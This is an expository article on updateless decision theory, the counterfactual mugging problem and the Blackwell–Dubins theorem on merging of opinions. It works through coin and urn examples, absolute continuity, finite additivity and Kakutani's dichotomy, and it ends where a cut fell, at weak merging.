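# Why priors wash out for agents that update and persist for updateless agents

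## Priors, updating and choosing a policy in advance

In Bayesian decision theory, an agent expresses its uncertainty as probabilities, revises them when evidence arrives, and picks the act with the highest expected utility, which is the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. The agent's prior is the set of probabilities it holds before it receives the evidence in question, and it can choose almost any prior without violating the probability calculus. This freedom looks like a problem, since two agents could reason correctly and still disagree about nearly everything. The usual answer is that priors "wash out", meaning that agents whose priors are compatible, in a sense that the merging theorem makes exact, come to nearly the same opinions once they have seen enough of the same evidence.

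That answer concerns agents that revise their probabilities and then act on the revised ones. Since 2009, some decision theorists, many of them writing on the internet forum LessWrong, have studied updateless agents, which choose a complete plan using their original prior and carry it out whatever they later observe. These agents get the same evidence as any others, but it is much less clear whether their priors ever stop mattering.

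### One coin, two histories

Someone draws a coin from a bag of two. One coin lands heads 75% of the time, and the other lands tails 75% of the time. The agent assigns each coin a prior probability of 50% of being the one drawn. The agent watches one toss, guesses the next, and wins $8 for a correct guess.

If the toss comes up heads, the agent conditions on it by replacing each probability P(A) with P(A | heads), the probability of A given heads. The heads-leaning coin had a 3/4 chance of landing heads and the tails-leaning coin a 1/4 chance, so the probability that the coin is the heads-leaning one rises from 1/2 to 3/4. The probability of heads on the next toss becomes 3/4 × 3/4 + 1/4 × 1/4 = 5/8. Guessing heads is now worth $5 on average, and guessing tails $3.

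The agent could also have planned the whole game before the toss. A history is the finite sequence of observations an agent has received so far, and at the moment of the guess there are two possible histories, "heads" and "tails". A policy assigns an act to every history the agent might face. Two guesses for each of two histories make four policies, and the prior alone fixes what each is worth:

| Policy | Guess after heads | Guess after tails | Average winnings under the prior |
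|---|---|---|---|
| Always heads | heads | heads | $4 |
| Always tails | tails | tails | $4 |
| Copy the toss | heads | tails | $5 |
| Reverse the toss | tails | heads | $3 |

Copying comes out on top because two tosses of either coin match with probability 9/16 + 1/16 = 5/8.

### The updating rule and the updateless rule

An updating agent waits for its history h, conditions on it, and takes the act a that maximises

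Σ_w P(w | h) · U(w, a)

where w runs over possible worlds (complete ways that events could go) and U is utility. An updateless agent follows the policy π that maximises

Σ_w P(w) · U(w, π)

and when h arrives it does whatever π prescribes for h. No "given h" appears in the updateless sum. The weights P(w) are the agent's evaluation prior, the fixed prior by which it ranks policies, and they are the same on the last day of its life as on the first. In the coin game the two rules lead to the same guesses: the updating agent works out "heads after heads, tails after tails" one history at a time, and the updateless agent reads it off the table.

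Wei Dai proposed the updateless rule in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009). Dai modelled an agent as a program S that receives an input X, containing all its memories and sensory data, and must return an output. The world is a larger program that calls S. The agent is unsure which world-program is real, so it cares about how each program on a list turns out, and it returns the output with the best average result across the list. Observations still matter because some programs on the list never call S with input X. Unless those programs depend on S's output in some other way, they run the same whatever S returns, so the agent can ignore them when it compares outputs. Dai saw no need to set their probabilities to zero and rescale the rest. According to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of decision theory*, his post appeared on 13 August 2009 and did not yet use the name "updateless decision theory".

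Dai's first version chose the best output for one input at a time. He later explained, in a passage that also appears in the discussion of Diffractor's *UDT1.01* (2024), that he had assumed these choices would somehow add up to the best overall policy. They may not, as an example in LessWrong's encyclopedia entry *Updateless Decision Theory* shows. Someone flips a coin, shows it to the agent, and offers a choice of $10 or $20. They also simulate what the agent would have chosen had the coin landed the other way, and pay nothing if the two choices differ. An agent that picks one output at a time and expects its counterpart to say $10 does best by saying $10 too, so it can get stuck with the smaller amount. An agent that ranks whole policies compares "$10 either way" with "$20 either way" and takes the $20.

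Dai's repair, known as UDT1.1, is the version that matches the formula above. McAllister, in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, writes it out in full: for every mapping f from inputs to outputs, the agent sums M(f, E) · U(E) over the possible execution histories E of the world-programs, where M(f, E) is the probability that E would occur if the agent implemented f. It does this before looking at any input, finds the best mapping, and from then on looks up its answers. (McAllister lets the policy act on the probabilities, where the formula above lets it act on the utilities. For present purposes that is bookkeeping.)

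### Counterfactual mugging

The updating rule and the updateless rule give different answers to a problem that Vladimir Nesov posted in *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009), five months before Dai's theory. A predictor named Omega, whom the agent knows to be honest and reliable, tosses a fair coin. It lands tails, and Omega asks the agent for $100. Omega says it would have paid the agent $10,000 if the coin had landed heads, provided that the agent is one that pays on tails. The agent learns of this arrangement only after the toss. It will never meet Omega again, so paying cannot improve its reputation or get it a better deal next time.

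Taking utility to be linear in dollars, there are two policies to compare:

| Policy | Heads (probability 1/2) | Tails (probability 1/2) | Value before the toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay if asked | +$10,000 | −$100 | $4,950 |
| Refuse if asked | $0 | $0 | $0 |

The expected value of paying is 1/2 × $10,000 − 1/2 × $100 = $4,950, so the updateless agent pays. The updating agent first conditions on Omega's report that the coin landed tails. The probability of heads is then zero, so the $10,000 no longer counts toward the expected value, and the agent refuses because paying would only lose it $100.

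Omega can be fallible. Dai required only that choosing to pay make Omega sufficiently more likely to predict payment. Suppose Omega predicts payment with probability q for an agent that would pay and r for one that would refuse. With Nesov's payoffs, paying has the higher expected value before the toss whenever 5,000q − 50 > 5,000r. This means q must exceed r by more than one percentage point, which a fairly good judge of character could achieve.

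The updating agent's refusal conflicts with its own earlier judgement. Had someone described the game before the toss, the agent would have seen that being a payer was worth $4,950, and it would have tried to bind itself to paying. Nesov suggests a contract with a third party under which the agent forfeits $1,000 if it turns Omega down, so that after tails, paying $100 is cheaper. This conflict is an example of dynamic inconsistency, which LessWrong defines as strictly preferring, in some cases, to commit early to a different choice from the one the agent would make in the moment. The entry finds this fault in both of the leading decision theories. Causal decision theory ranks acts by what they bring about, and evidential decision theory ranks them by what one should expect given that one performs them, but adherents of both refuse to pay after the toss.

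A causal agent will commit to paying only if it is offered the chance before Omega examines the agent, because only then does its commitment help cause the prediction. An evidential agent will still commit after the examination, provided the coin has not been tossed. All of this assumes that the agent is sure it is the real one. If Omega predicts by running a simulation, an agent that gives some probability to being the simulated copy may pay even though it updates.

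This result is compatible with the textbook view in economics that Bayesian updating keeps an agent consistent over time, though the two can seem to conflict. The economists Hanany and Klibanoff, in *Updating Ambiguity Averse Preferences*, call dynamic consistency the primary justification for updating. If an agent maximises expected utility, conditioning implies that its later preferences respect its earlier plans, and the converse also holds. In an ordinary decision tree, what the agent receives in one branch (one of the ways events could unfold from a given point) depends only on what it does in that branch, so conditioning can discard the other branches without losing anything relevant to the choice. Omega's offer contains a cross-branch payoff, meaning that what the agent receives in the heads branch depends on what it does in the tails branch. Conditioning on tails discards that payoff,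 which was what made paying attractive.

People still disagree about whether one ought to pay. In the comments on *Counterfactual Mugging*, one person says he would have agreed to the deal at even odds, but sees no reason to keep an agreement he never made now that the odds are 1 and 0. Another points out that the agent knows more after the toss than before it, and that rational agents are supposed to use what they know. Those who favor paying often argue that if you want to be the sort of person who does X when Y happens, you had better do X when Y happens. On this view, an AI able to rewrite itself would turn itself into an agent that pays as soon as it could. DiGiovanni's *Against dynamic consistency* rejects the demand for consistency over time. It follows Hedden's idea of time-slice rationality, on which a person at different times is not a single decision-maker bound to one plan.

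We can calculate that paying has the higher value before the toss. Whether an agent should still use that value as its standard after the toss is a normative question that we can't settle by calculation. But we can ask what happens to an updateless agent's prior without first deciding whether to be updateless.

### What stays fixed and what does not

Although the name suggests otherwise, an updateless agent can respond to new information. Its policy is a function of history, so its actions can depend on anything it might observe. In the coin game, the best policy copies the toss, so an updateless agent that ignored the toss would violate its own decision rule. A commenter under *Counterfactual Mugging* took the theory to mean a policy set once with no room for new information, and someone replied that being updateless "doesn't prevent doing different actions in different circumstances".

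Dai gave an example in which an updateless agent behaves exactly like one that updates. An urn holds five red balls and five white. The agent predicts the colour of each ball as it comes out, and its score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the colour that appeared. The program contains no code for Bayes' rule. The policy with the best average score across all 10! possible values of the number that sets the drawing order is to state the number of red balls left divided by the total left, just as conditioning would. In Dai's sample run, the agent's probability of red starts at 0.5, drops to 4/9 after one red ball and 3/8 after two, rises to 3/7 when a white ball appears, and reaches 0 once the last red ball is gone.

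An updateless agent can learn, in the everyday sense, and act on what it learns. It may even keep a running set of conditioned probabilities, and in Nesov's problem it can say with full confidence that the coin landed tails. But no observation changes the weights it uses to judge policies.

The choice of policy therefore depends heavily on the evaluation prior, and it isn't always obvious where that prior comes from. Nesov's story opens with Omega announcing tails, yet the calculation that favours paying gives heads a probability of one half. Abram Demski (2024), in *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, notes that whoever analyses the problem supplies this prior by working backwards from the story. A real agent would have started out earlier, with a broad and rather ignorant prior, and would have had to learn that it was facing Omega. Cole Wyeth (2025), in *Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism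 (and consistency)*, considers treating updateless choices as commitments that the agent makes retroactively, based on what it believed at or shortly after the start of its existence. If the agent uses its beliefs from an earlier time, it fixes the weights with less knowledge.

### Washout of opinions and washout of choices

In the earlier example of the bag with two coins, we can add a second agent whose prior favours the heads-leaning coin by nine to one. Both agents watch many tosses. Each heads multiplies an agent's odds on the heads-leaning coin by three, and each tails divides them by three. When there have been ten more tails than heads, the even-handed agent's odds are 1 to 59,049 and the other agent's are 9 to 59,049. The ratio between their odds always stays at nine, but both now give the heads-leaning coin a probability below two in ten thousand. Washout of opinions is this fading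 of the prior's influence on an agent's beliefs as evidence accumulates.

Washout of choices is the fading of the prior's influence on what the agent does. If the two agents update, it accompanies the washout of opinions, because an updating agent computes its act from its current opinions. After a single tails they would guess differently, since the second agent still thinks heads more likely. Once tails lead by three, both guess tails. In general, when opinions converge and the stakes stay bounded, acts converge too, except where two options are almost tied.

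An updateless agent computes its act from its prior probabilities, so two updateless agents can act differently even when they agree about what happened. Suppose that in counterfactual mugging, one agent gives heads on Omega's coin probability 1/2 and another gives it 1/1,000. Both then learn that the coin landed tails. If they are updating agents, both refuse to pay. If they are updateless, each pays only if paying was a good policy by its own prior, which requires p × $10,000 > (1 − p) × $100, where p is the prior probability of heads. This holds when p is above 1/101, so the first agent pays and the second refuses. More evidence about the toss could not remove this difference, because both already know the result.

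Demski concludes that updateless decision theory does not learn by default, and he supports this with a version in which Omega returns every week to collect on the same toss. Yet in the urn and the coin game, an updateless agent behaves just as an updating agent would. When the prior washes out of an updating agent's opinions, it also washes out of its choices, with small exceptions. Whether this holds for an updateless agent depends on the decision problem, even when the evidence and the opinions are exactly the same.

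## How shared evidence brings different priors together

The two agents with the bag of coins came to agree although their priors differed. David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962 that something similar happens much more generally. Their theorem doesn't require a short list of hypotheses or independent tosses, and it establishes agreement on every question about the future at once. Parmigiani (2012), in *The Contributions of David Blackwell to Bayesian Decision Theory*, counts it among Blackwell's three cornerstone contributions to the field and describes the agents it covers as rational and "not too opinionated".

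### The theorem

Two agents, A and B, start with priors P and Q and watch the same infinite sequence of observations. Each prior is a probability distribution over infinite sequences, so it already assigns a probability to every finite history and every long-run pattern. After n observations, both agents condition on the history h_n. A's beliefs about the rest of the sequence are then P(· | h_n), and B's are Q(· | h_n).

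Blackwell and Dubins measure the disagreement that remains by the total variation distance, which is the largest gap between the two agents' probabilities for any single event:

d_n = sup_E |P(E | h_n) − Q(E | h_n)|

Here E runs over all events in the future, and "sup" means the smallest number that no gap exceeds. The distance is 0 when the agents agree about everything. It is 1 when one agent is certain of something that the other rules out. (Some writers double it, so that it runs from 0 to 2.)

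This measure is strict because E can be any event about the unseen part of the sequence. For a coin, E could be the event that over half of the remaining flips land heads, or that the limiting fraction of heads is exactly 1/2 (Liang 2022, *Information and Learning in Economic Theory*). Two agents can give almost the same forecast for the next toss and still have a large d_n because they disagree about the long run.

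The theorem has one main condition: Q must be absolutely continuous with respect to P, which means that every event that P gives probability zero also has probability zero under Q. B may think some events far more likely than A does, but B may not give any positive probability to an event that A has ruled out. Blackwell and Dubins proved that:

If Q is absolutely continuous with respect to P, then with Q-probability one, d_n → 0 as n → ∞.

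"With Q-probability one" means that B's prior gives probability one to the set of sequences along which the gap closes. So before any evidence arrives, B is certain that A will come round to B's forecasts, or that the two will meet somewhere. For A to be equally certain, P must also be absolutely continuous with respect to Q. In that case the two priors agree on which events have probability zero, and they may disagree about the probability of everything else. (The theorem also requires that conditional probabilities for the future given the past exist, which is a mild condition that every coin example satisfies.)

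### Why the gap closes

The proof follows a single number, the likelihood ratio

Z_n = Q(h_n) / P(h_n)

which compares how probable the two priors made the history that actually occurred. Before any observation it equals 1. If B thought the history twice as likely as A did, it equals 2.

The likelihood ratio is a martingale under P. This means that its expected value after the next observation, worked out with A's probabilities, is its present value. Write hx for the history h followed by the observation x. Since P(hx) = P(h) · P(x | h), we have

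Σ_x P(x | h) · Q(hx)/P(hx) = Σ_x Q(hx)/P(h) = Q(h)/P(h)

One can think of Z_n as the fortune of a gambler who starts with $1, bets at odds that A considers fair, and divides the money among the possible outcomes in proportion to B's probabilities. A expects the gambler to break even on every round.

The mathematician Joseph Doob showed that a martingale that never drops below zero settles on a finite limit with probability one. Roughly, if the ratio kept swinging between 1 and 2 forever, someone could make an unlimited expected profit by repeatedly buying at 1 and selling at 2, which is impossible when the bets are at fair odds.

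Because Q is absolutely continuous with respect to P, it has a density Z with respect to P. Z is a function of the whole infinite sequence that converts P-probabilities into Q-probabilities. For every event E, Q(E) is the expected value under P of Z, with Z counted as zero where E does not occur. The likelihood ratio Z_n is A's expectation of Z given the history so far, and it converges to Z as the history grows.

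The limit Z is positive with Q-probability one, so B is certain that the ratio will not converge to zero. This follows because, if E is the event that Z = 0, its Q-probability is the expected value of Z counted only where Z is zero, which is zero.

QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions*, a lecture on the theorem, then connects this ratio to the agents' forecasts. After history h_n, the density of B's conditional distribution with respect to A's is

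Z / Z_n

The numerator and the denominator approach the same positive number, so the quotient approaches one. If it equalled one everywhere, the two conditional distributions would be identical.

There is still a step from here to agreement about all events, because Z depends on the whole sequence and the agents have seen only part of it. At time n they can only assign probabilities to the possible values of Z/Z_n. The total variation distance is A's conditional expectation of the amount by which Z/Z_n exceeds one, counting zero where it doesn't. Pick a small number ε. The cases in which the excess is at most ε contribute at most ε to that expectation. The remaining cases contribute at most the probability that B gives them, so

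d_n ≤ ε + Q(Z/Z_n > 1 + ε | h_n)

The last term tends to zero. Let F_m be the event that Z/Z_k exceeds 1 + ε for at least one k ≥ m. Since Z/Z_k converges to one, with Q-probability one the actual sequence lies outside F_m once m is large enough. For any such m, B's conditional probability of F_m goes to zero as the history lengthens, because an agent's probability for an event determined by the full sequence converges to one if the event occurs and to zero if it doesn't. For n ≥ m, the ratio Z/Z_n can exceed 1 + ε only if F_m occurs. So d_n eventually falls below 2ε and stays there. Since ε can be arbitrarily small, d_n tends to zero.

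The gap need not shrink at every step. In an example from QuantEcon, one of five outcomes will occur. A gives each probability 1/5, while B gives them 0, 1/5, 1/5, 1/5 and 2/5, so the distance between their beliefs is 0.2. An observation reveals whether the outcome is among the first two or the last three. If it is among the first two, the distance rises to 0.5, and otherwise it falls to about 0.17. On average the distance rises, to 0.30 by A's probabilities and 0.23 by B's. The next observation reveals the outcome and ends the disagreement.

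### Why the probabilities must be countably additive

Blackwell and Dubins assume that all probabilities are countably additive, meaning that for any infinite list of mutually exclusive events, the probability that one of them happens equals the sum of their separate probabilities. The weaker rule of finite additivity requires this only for finite lists. Stewart and Nielsen, in *Another Approach to Consensus and Maximally Informed Opinions with Increasing Evidence*, point out that philosophers dispute whether rational opinion must be countably additive, but that nobody disputes the role of countable additivity in the mathematics of merging. The density Z, Doob's convergence result and the last step of the proof all rely on it.

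Without countable additivity, shared evidence can fail to bring different priors together. Suppose an alarm will either ring on some future day or never ring. A gives "never" a probability of 50%, and B gives it 10%. Both think that if the alarm does ring, each particular day has probability zero, although it must ring on one of them. Then neither agent's probability of "never" changes, however many days pass without a ring. Finite additivity allows these probabilities, but countable additivity rules them out because the probabilities of the individual days would have to sum to one, and infinitely many zeros sum to zero.

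The two agents agree on which events have probability zero. Suppose the alarm stays silent for a thousand days. Both hypotheses gave this silence probability one, "never" by definition and the lottery because it gives zero to each of the first thousand days. Conditioning on the silence therefore changes nothing, and the agents stay at 50% and 10%. If the alarm never rings, which A considers as likely as not, the gap of 0.4 never closes. Under countable additivity, the probability of a ring after day n would have to shrink towards zero as n grows. A long silence would then favour "never" for both agents, and they would converge.

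Pomatto, Al-Najjar and Sandroni (2014) say that an opinion P has the "Blackwell–Dubins property" if its conditional probabilities merge with those of every opinion absolutely continuous with respect to P. An opinion may lack this property, but the Blackwell–Dubins theorem guarantees it when probabilities are countably additive.

### Two agents and one coin

Suppose A and B are watching tosses of a coin with an unknown chance p of landing heads. Each starts with a Beta distribution over p. A Beta(a, b) distribution has density proportional to p^(a−1)(1 − p)^(b−1), and it assigns probability a/(a + b) to heads on the next toss. After k heads in n tosses, Beta(a, b) updates to Beta(a + k, b + n − k).

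A starts with Beta(1,1), which spreads probability evenly over all biases. B starts with Beta(1,9), which leans heavily towards tails. After k heads in n tosses, their forecasts of heads are

A: (1 + k)/(2 + n)  B: (1 + k)/(10 + n)

Leonard Savage observed that the theorem is easy to apply in cases like this one. If both agents treat the tosses as independent once the bias is known, their opinions about whole sequences satisfy absolute continuity exactly when their opinions about the bias do. Beta(1,1) and Beta(1,9) give probability zero to the same sets of biases, so the condition holds in both directions, and each agent is certain that their opinions will merge.

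Suppose half the tosses land heads:

| Tosses | Heads | A's forecast of heads | B's forecast of heads | Likelihood ratio Q(h)/P(h) | Total variation distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.100 | 1 | 0.68 |
| 100 | 50 | 0.500 | 0.464 | 0.045 | 0.29 |
| 1,000 | 500 | 0.500 | 0.496 | 0.036 | 0.10 |

The likelihood ratio approaches 9(1 − p)^8, not one, where p is the long-run fraction of heads. For p = 1/2 the limit is 9/256, or about 0.035, so B's prior made a long balanced history about 28 times less probable than A's prior did. Further tosses will not remove that disagreement about the past. But the factor is nearly the same for every future that remains plausible, so it cancels when the agents condition, and their predictions converge.

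The gap between the agents' forecasts for the next toss shrinks much faster than the total variation distance. After 100 tosses the forecasts differ by less than four percentage points, but the agents still differ by 29 points on whether the long-run fraction of heads will exceed about 0.484. A gives this a probability of about 63% and B about 34%. QuantEcon shows that in this model the distance between the agents' opinions about the whole future equals the distance between their opinions about the bias, because the long-run fraction of heads reveals the bias.

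The agents' forecasts converge faster than their full opinions about the bias. When half the tosses land heads, the centres of those opinions are about 4/n apart, and each opinion has a standard deviation of about 1/(2√n). The total variation distance depends on how much the opinions overlap, so it shrinks in proportion to the ratio of those two numbers and is about 3.2/√n. Four times as many tosses will therefore cut the gap between the forecasts to a quarter but only halve the total variation distance. More extreme priors take longer to converge. QuantEcon simulated two agents watching a coin with a bias of 0.65, with Beta(1,8) and Beta(8,1) priors and first forecasts of 0.11 and 0.89. The total variation distance between their opinions started at 0.99 and was still 0.23 after 600 tosses.

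This theorem is easy to confuse with a related one by Doob, who proved that an agent's opinion about the bias will concentrate around the true value, except possibly when that value lies in a set to which the agent's prior gives probability zero. If this happens to two agents, their opinions concentrate around the same point, but the total variation distance between them can still be large, because two narrow peaks can close in on the same point and barely overlap. The Beta agents merge because the distance between their peaks shrinks faster than the width of the peaks.

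The theorem applies to sequences drawn from the agents' own priors, which treat the coin's bias as uncertain. A Beta prior gives any exact bias, such as 1/2 or 0.65, probability zero, so the theorem does not guarantee merging for a coin with a fixed bias. The Bernstein–von Mises theorem shows that the two agents still merge with each other in that case.

The agents' opinions do not converge over time unless the agents condition on what they observe. Blackwell and Dubins close their paper with this caution, using an example of the same form as the bag of two coins. One agent gives the heads-leaning coin a probability of 1/2, and the other gives it 9/10. Before any toss, their probabilities that the first toss will land heads are 0.5 and 0.7. Without conditioning, they give the same two probabilities for every later toss, including the millionth. This matters for the updateless agent because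 its evaluation prior consists of unconditioned probabilities of this kind.

### From near-agreement in opinion to near-agreement in value

When utility is bounded, the total variation distance also limits how far the agents can disagree about the value of an act. Suppose that every outcome has a utility between 0 and M. We can then write the expected utility of an act a after history h as

E[U(a) | h] = ∫₀^M P(U(a) > t | h) dt

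An act's expected utility is the integral, over thresholds t from 0 to M, of the probability that the act will yield more than t. The two agents' probabilities differ by at most d_n at each threshold, so their expected utilities for the act differ by at most M · d_n. As their opinions merge, the agents come to assign almost the same expected utility to each available act.

Neither agent will therefore think the other's choice is a serious mistake. Suppose A prefers act a and B prefers act b. B values b at least as highly as a, and A's value for each act differs from B's by at most M · d_n. So A thinks B is giving up at most 2M · d_n.

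A and B can still act differently. In the earlier game, a correct guess about the next toss wins $8. A guesses heads whenever heads have outnumbered tails, while B needs heads to be ahead by more than eight. So when heads lead by between one and seven, A guesses heads and B guesses tails. This can happen after any number of tosses, but the difference in expected winnings between the two guesses shrinks as tosses accumulate. With 502 heads in 1,000 tosses, A values a guess of heads at $4.016 and a guess of tails at $3.984, and B's values are almost exactly the reverse. Each therefore expects the other's guess to win about three cents less on average than its own.

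If the coin is perfectly fair, then with probability one the lead will pass through this range infinitely often, and the agents will keep disagreeing from time to time about what to guess. With any other bias, the lead eventually leaves the range for good. Both priors give a bias of exactly 1/2 probability zero, so A and B are each certain that from some point on they will always make the same guesses.

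If utility is unbounded, the agents' valuations may not converge even when their forecasts do. Suppose that after n tosses, half of them heads, someone offers both agents a ticket that pays $n if the next toss lands heads. Their forecasts differ by about 4/n, but the payoff grows in proportion to n, so their valuations of the ticket still differ by about $4 as n grows. The exact difference is $3.64 after 100 tosses and $3.96 after 1,000.

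The bound M · d_n concerns expected utilities given h, so it does not apply directly to an updateless agent.

### The reply to the charge of subjectivity

Critics of Bayesianism have long complained that freely chosen priors lead to personal conclusions, which seem a poor basis for science. Savage answered in 1954 that evidence makes the initial differences fade. His result covered finitely many hypotheses and repeated independent observations, and the Blackwell–Dubins theorem supported the same answer in a much wider range of cases. Stewart and Nielsen trace this defence from Savage through Mark Schervish and Teddy Seidenfeld (1990) to John Earman (1992), and sum it up as the claim that initial subjectivity is of "mere transient significance".

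The defence is that people who start with different priors and look at the same data have good reason to expect agreement. It treats the choice of prior as personal, so no one has to find the uniquely correct one. A and B can each derive the expectation of agreement from the prior they already hold, without asking a neutral judge which of them is right.

Schervish and Seidenfeld extended the result from two people to larger groups. Suppose a set contains finitely many priors that agree on which events have probability zero, along with every weighted average of those priors. With probability one, the largest distance between any two members of the set goes to zero as they are conditioned on more evidence. This happens because conditioning a weighted average of the priors gives a weighted average of the conditioned priors, though with new weights, and two such averages can never be further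 apart than the two most distant conditioned priors. A community with a wide range of views can therefore converge at the pace of its most distant members.

Real evidence is also less certain than a recorded coin toss. Richard Jeffrey proposed a rule for updating when an experience only makes some proposition more or less probable, as when someone sees a cloth by candlelight and thinks it is probably green. Simon Huttegger showed that opinions can merge under Jeffrey's rule too, given extra assumptions, including that an agent's future probabilities equal its present ones on average. Stewart and Nielsen extended Huttegger's result to the kind of sets of priors Schervish and Seidenfeld had studied.

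Merging "with Q-probability one" is guaranteed only according to the agent's own prior, and an agent with a bad prior can be certain of things that don't happen. In *Asymptotic uniqueness in long-term prediction*, Vovk (2023) proves a version that avoids this problem by replacing probability with betting. Two forecasters repeatedly announce probabilities for the whole future. A third player, Sceptic, starts with $1 against each of them and may never go into debt. Sceptic buys tickets that pay out if a particular run of observations comes next, at prices equal to the forecasters' own probabilities. If Sceptic's winnings against a forecaster grow without limit, that forecaster has predicted badly.

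Vovk shows that Sceptic has a strategy that guarantees that either the two forecasts converge in total variation or at least one of Sceptic's fortunes becomes infinite. When the forecasts are further apart than some fixed amount, Sceptic buys tickets from each forecaster that pay more on the runs the other forecaster considers relatively likely. One of these bets may lose money, but Vovk chooses the payoffs so that the product of the two fortunes grows by at least a fixed factor whatever happens. If the forecasters keep disagreeing, the product grows without limit, so at least one of the fortunes must too.

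This result holds for every sequence of observations and doesn't assume that either forecaster's opinions are absolutely continuous with respect to the other's. But it no longer guarantees agreement. Two forecasters may differ forever, though at least one will then have losses that grow without limit. Vovk takes this to support a remark that the geophysicist and statistician Harold Jeffreys made in 1938, that "scientific disagreements tend to disappear" as new data accumulate.

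The original theorem supports the subjectivist more strongly, because it shows that both agents expect to agree. But it applies only to priors that already agree about which events have probability zero, and that agreement is itself a fact about the priors. A critic can fairly reply that the defence has largely moved the subjective element from how probable the agents think things are to which things they consider possible at all.

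## Which priors merge, and what the theorem does not promise

Absolute continuity requires B to give probability zero to every event that A gives probability zero. When there are finitely many possible outcomes, A can easily ensure this by giving each one some probability. But there are uncountably many infinite sequences of observations, and no prior can give every one a positive probability. Every prior therefore gives probability zero to many events, and two agents can differ over which events those are without either being closed-minded in the ordinary sense.

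### Two agents, each certain of a different coin

Suppose A is certain that a coin is fair, and B is certain that it lands heads 75% of the time. Neither rules out any finite history. A gives ten heads in a row a probability of about 1 in 1,000, and B about 1 in 18. But by the law of large numbers, A is certain that the fraction of heads will tend to 1/2, and B is certain that it will tend to 3/4. The total variation distance between their priors is therefore 1, and it stays at 1 however many tosses they see, because conditioning on a finite history cannot change a probability of zero or one. Two priors are called mutually singular when, as here, some event has probability one under one prior and zero under the other.

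Zaffora Blando's *Bayesian Merging of Opinions and Algorithmic Randomness* distinguishes absolute continuity from a weaker, local version that covers only events that finitely many observations can settle. The two coin agents satisfy the local version but violate the full one as badly as possible. They agree about which histories are possible over the next million tosses, but this agreement does not make their opinions merge.

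Miller and Sanchirico (1996), in *The Role of Absolute Continuity in "Merging of Opinions" and "Rational Learning"*, use betting to explain why lasting disagreement always violates absolute continuity. Suppose A thinks each toss of a coin has a 0.5 chance of heads, and B thinks the chance is 0.75. A pays B $3 for every heads, and B pays A $5 for every tails. B expects to gain 0.75 × $3 − 0.25 × $5 = $1 per toss, and A expects to gain 0.5 × $5 − 0.5 × $3 = $1 per toss. Each is certain of winning an average of $1 per toss from the other in the long run. So the event that B's average winnings tend to $1 has probability one for B and zero for A.

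Their general proof works the same way. Suppose B gives positive probability to sequences along which the two opinions never merge. Then for some fixed ε, B also gives positive probability to sequences along which they differ infinitely often by more than ε about an event that finitely many further observations will settle. At each such disagreement, the agents can make a bet that each expects to win by $1. They settle each bet before making the next, and no payment exceeds $2/ε, so a law of large numbers applies. On those sequences, each agent is certain of winning on average, so B gives positive probability to an event that A has ruled out.

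Miller and Sanchirico think this makes the merging theorem less impressive, because absolute continuity is little more than eventual agreement itself. They suggest picturing a prior as an infinite tree in which every finite history is a node with its own forecast of the next observation. Any set of forecasts makes a coherent prior. If two people filled in their trees separately, the forecasts far out in one tree would have no reason to resemble those in the other. The Beta agents converged because both treated the tosses as independent given one unknown number, which is already a lot of agreement about how the world works.

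### Kakutani's dichotomy

Shizuo Kakutani showed in 1948 how closely two trees must match when both agents treat the observations as independent. Let A's probability of heads on toss i be p_i and B's be q_i, all strictly between zero and one. The overlap between the two forecasts is

ρ_i = √(p_i q_i) + √((1 − p_i)(1 − q_i))

which equals 1 when the forecasts are the same and is smaller otherwise. Kakutani proved that there are only two possibilities. If the infinite product ρ_1 × ρ_2 × ρ_3 × … is positive, the priors agree about which events have probability zero. If the product is zero, they are mutually singular. Provided that the forecasts stay a fixed distance away from zero and one, the product is positive exactly when the squared gaps (p_i − q_i)² have a finite sum.

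Suppose A thinks every toss is fair, while B gives heads on toss i a probability of 1/2 + 1/(4i). The squared gaps between their probabilities add up to about 0.10, so their opinions merge. Neither agent learns anything about future tosses from past ones, since both treat the tosses as independent. They merge because the sum of the squared gaps on the remaining tosses shrinks toward zero.

Now suppose B's probability is 1/2 + 1/(4√i) instead. The squared gaps, 1/(16i), have an infinite sum, so the priors are mutually singular. The agents' forecasts for the next toss still converge, differing by only one percentage point at toss 625. Both agents are also certain that the fraction of heads will tend to 1/2. To find an event they disagree about, we can score toss i as +1/√i for heads and −1/√i for tails, and divide the total after n tosses by the natural logarithm of n. A is certain that the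 result tends to 0, and B is certain that it tends to 1/2.

Absolute continuity covers even this statistic, which few people would think to compute. Miller and Sanchirico point out that whenever A is certain that a running statistic will converge to a particular value, B must also be certain of it.

### Why full merging needs absolute continuity

Pomatto and colleagues prove that if A gives every finite history a positive probability and A's opinions merge with B's, then B's prior Q must be absolutely continuous with respect to A's prior P. This holds even when the priors are only finitely additive, with adjusted definitions. Absolute continuity then requires that whenever A's probabilities for a sequence of events shrink to zero, B's do too. Merging requires that, for every ε > 0, B's probability that their opinions differ by more than ε shrinks to zero.

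Under finite additivity, however, absolute continuity does not guarantee merging, as the alarm example showed. Pomatto and colleagues show that a prior merges with every compatible prior exactly when it isn't a mixture of two different priors that both match it on every finite history. A's prior about the alarm fails this test because it mixes two hypotheses that no finite record can distinguish. Countably additive priors always pass, because their probabilities for finite histories determine all the others. Some priors that are only finitely additive also pass.

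Zaffora Blando offers an account of what absolute continuity amounts to in terms of computable agents' expectations about the world. An agent is computable if an algorithm can calculate its prior to any desired precision. Roughly, a sequence is algorithmically random relative to a prior if it obeys every statistical law that has probability 1 under the prior and that an algorithm can specify. For example, if a sequence of coin tosses is random relative to a fair-coin prior, half the tosses must land heads in the long run. If every sequence that is random relative to B's prior is also random relative to A's, then B is certain that A's opinions will merge with B's.

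This result holds for most standard definitions of randomness, but it fails for the weakest one, under which a random sequence can violate the law of large numbers. Several definitions give a condition stricter than absolute continuity, so they don't extend the theorem to any new pairs of priors. But they do clarify what the requirement means, which is that the agents must expect the same large-scale regularities in the data.

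### Agreement about the near future

Full merging requires agreement about the infinite future, which is more than most decisions need. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer introduced a less demanding condition, weak merging. For any fixed number k, the agents must come to agree about every event that the next k observations will settle. The coins with a gap of 1/(4√i) merge weakly, although their total variation distance is always 1.

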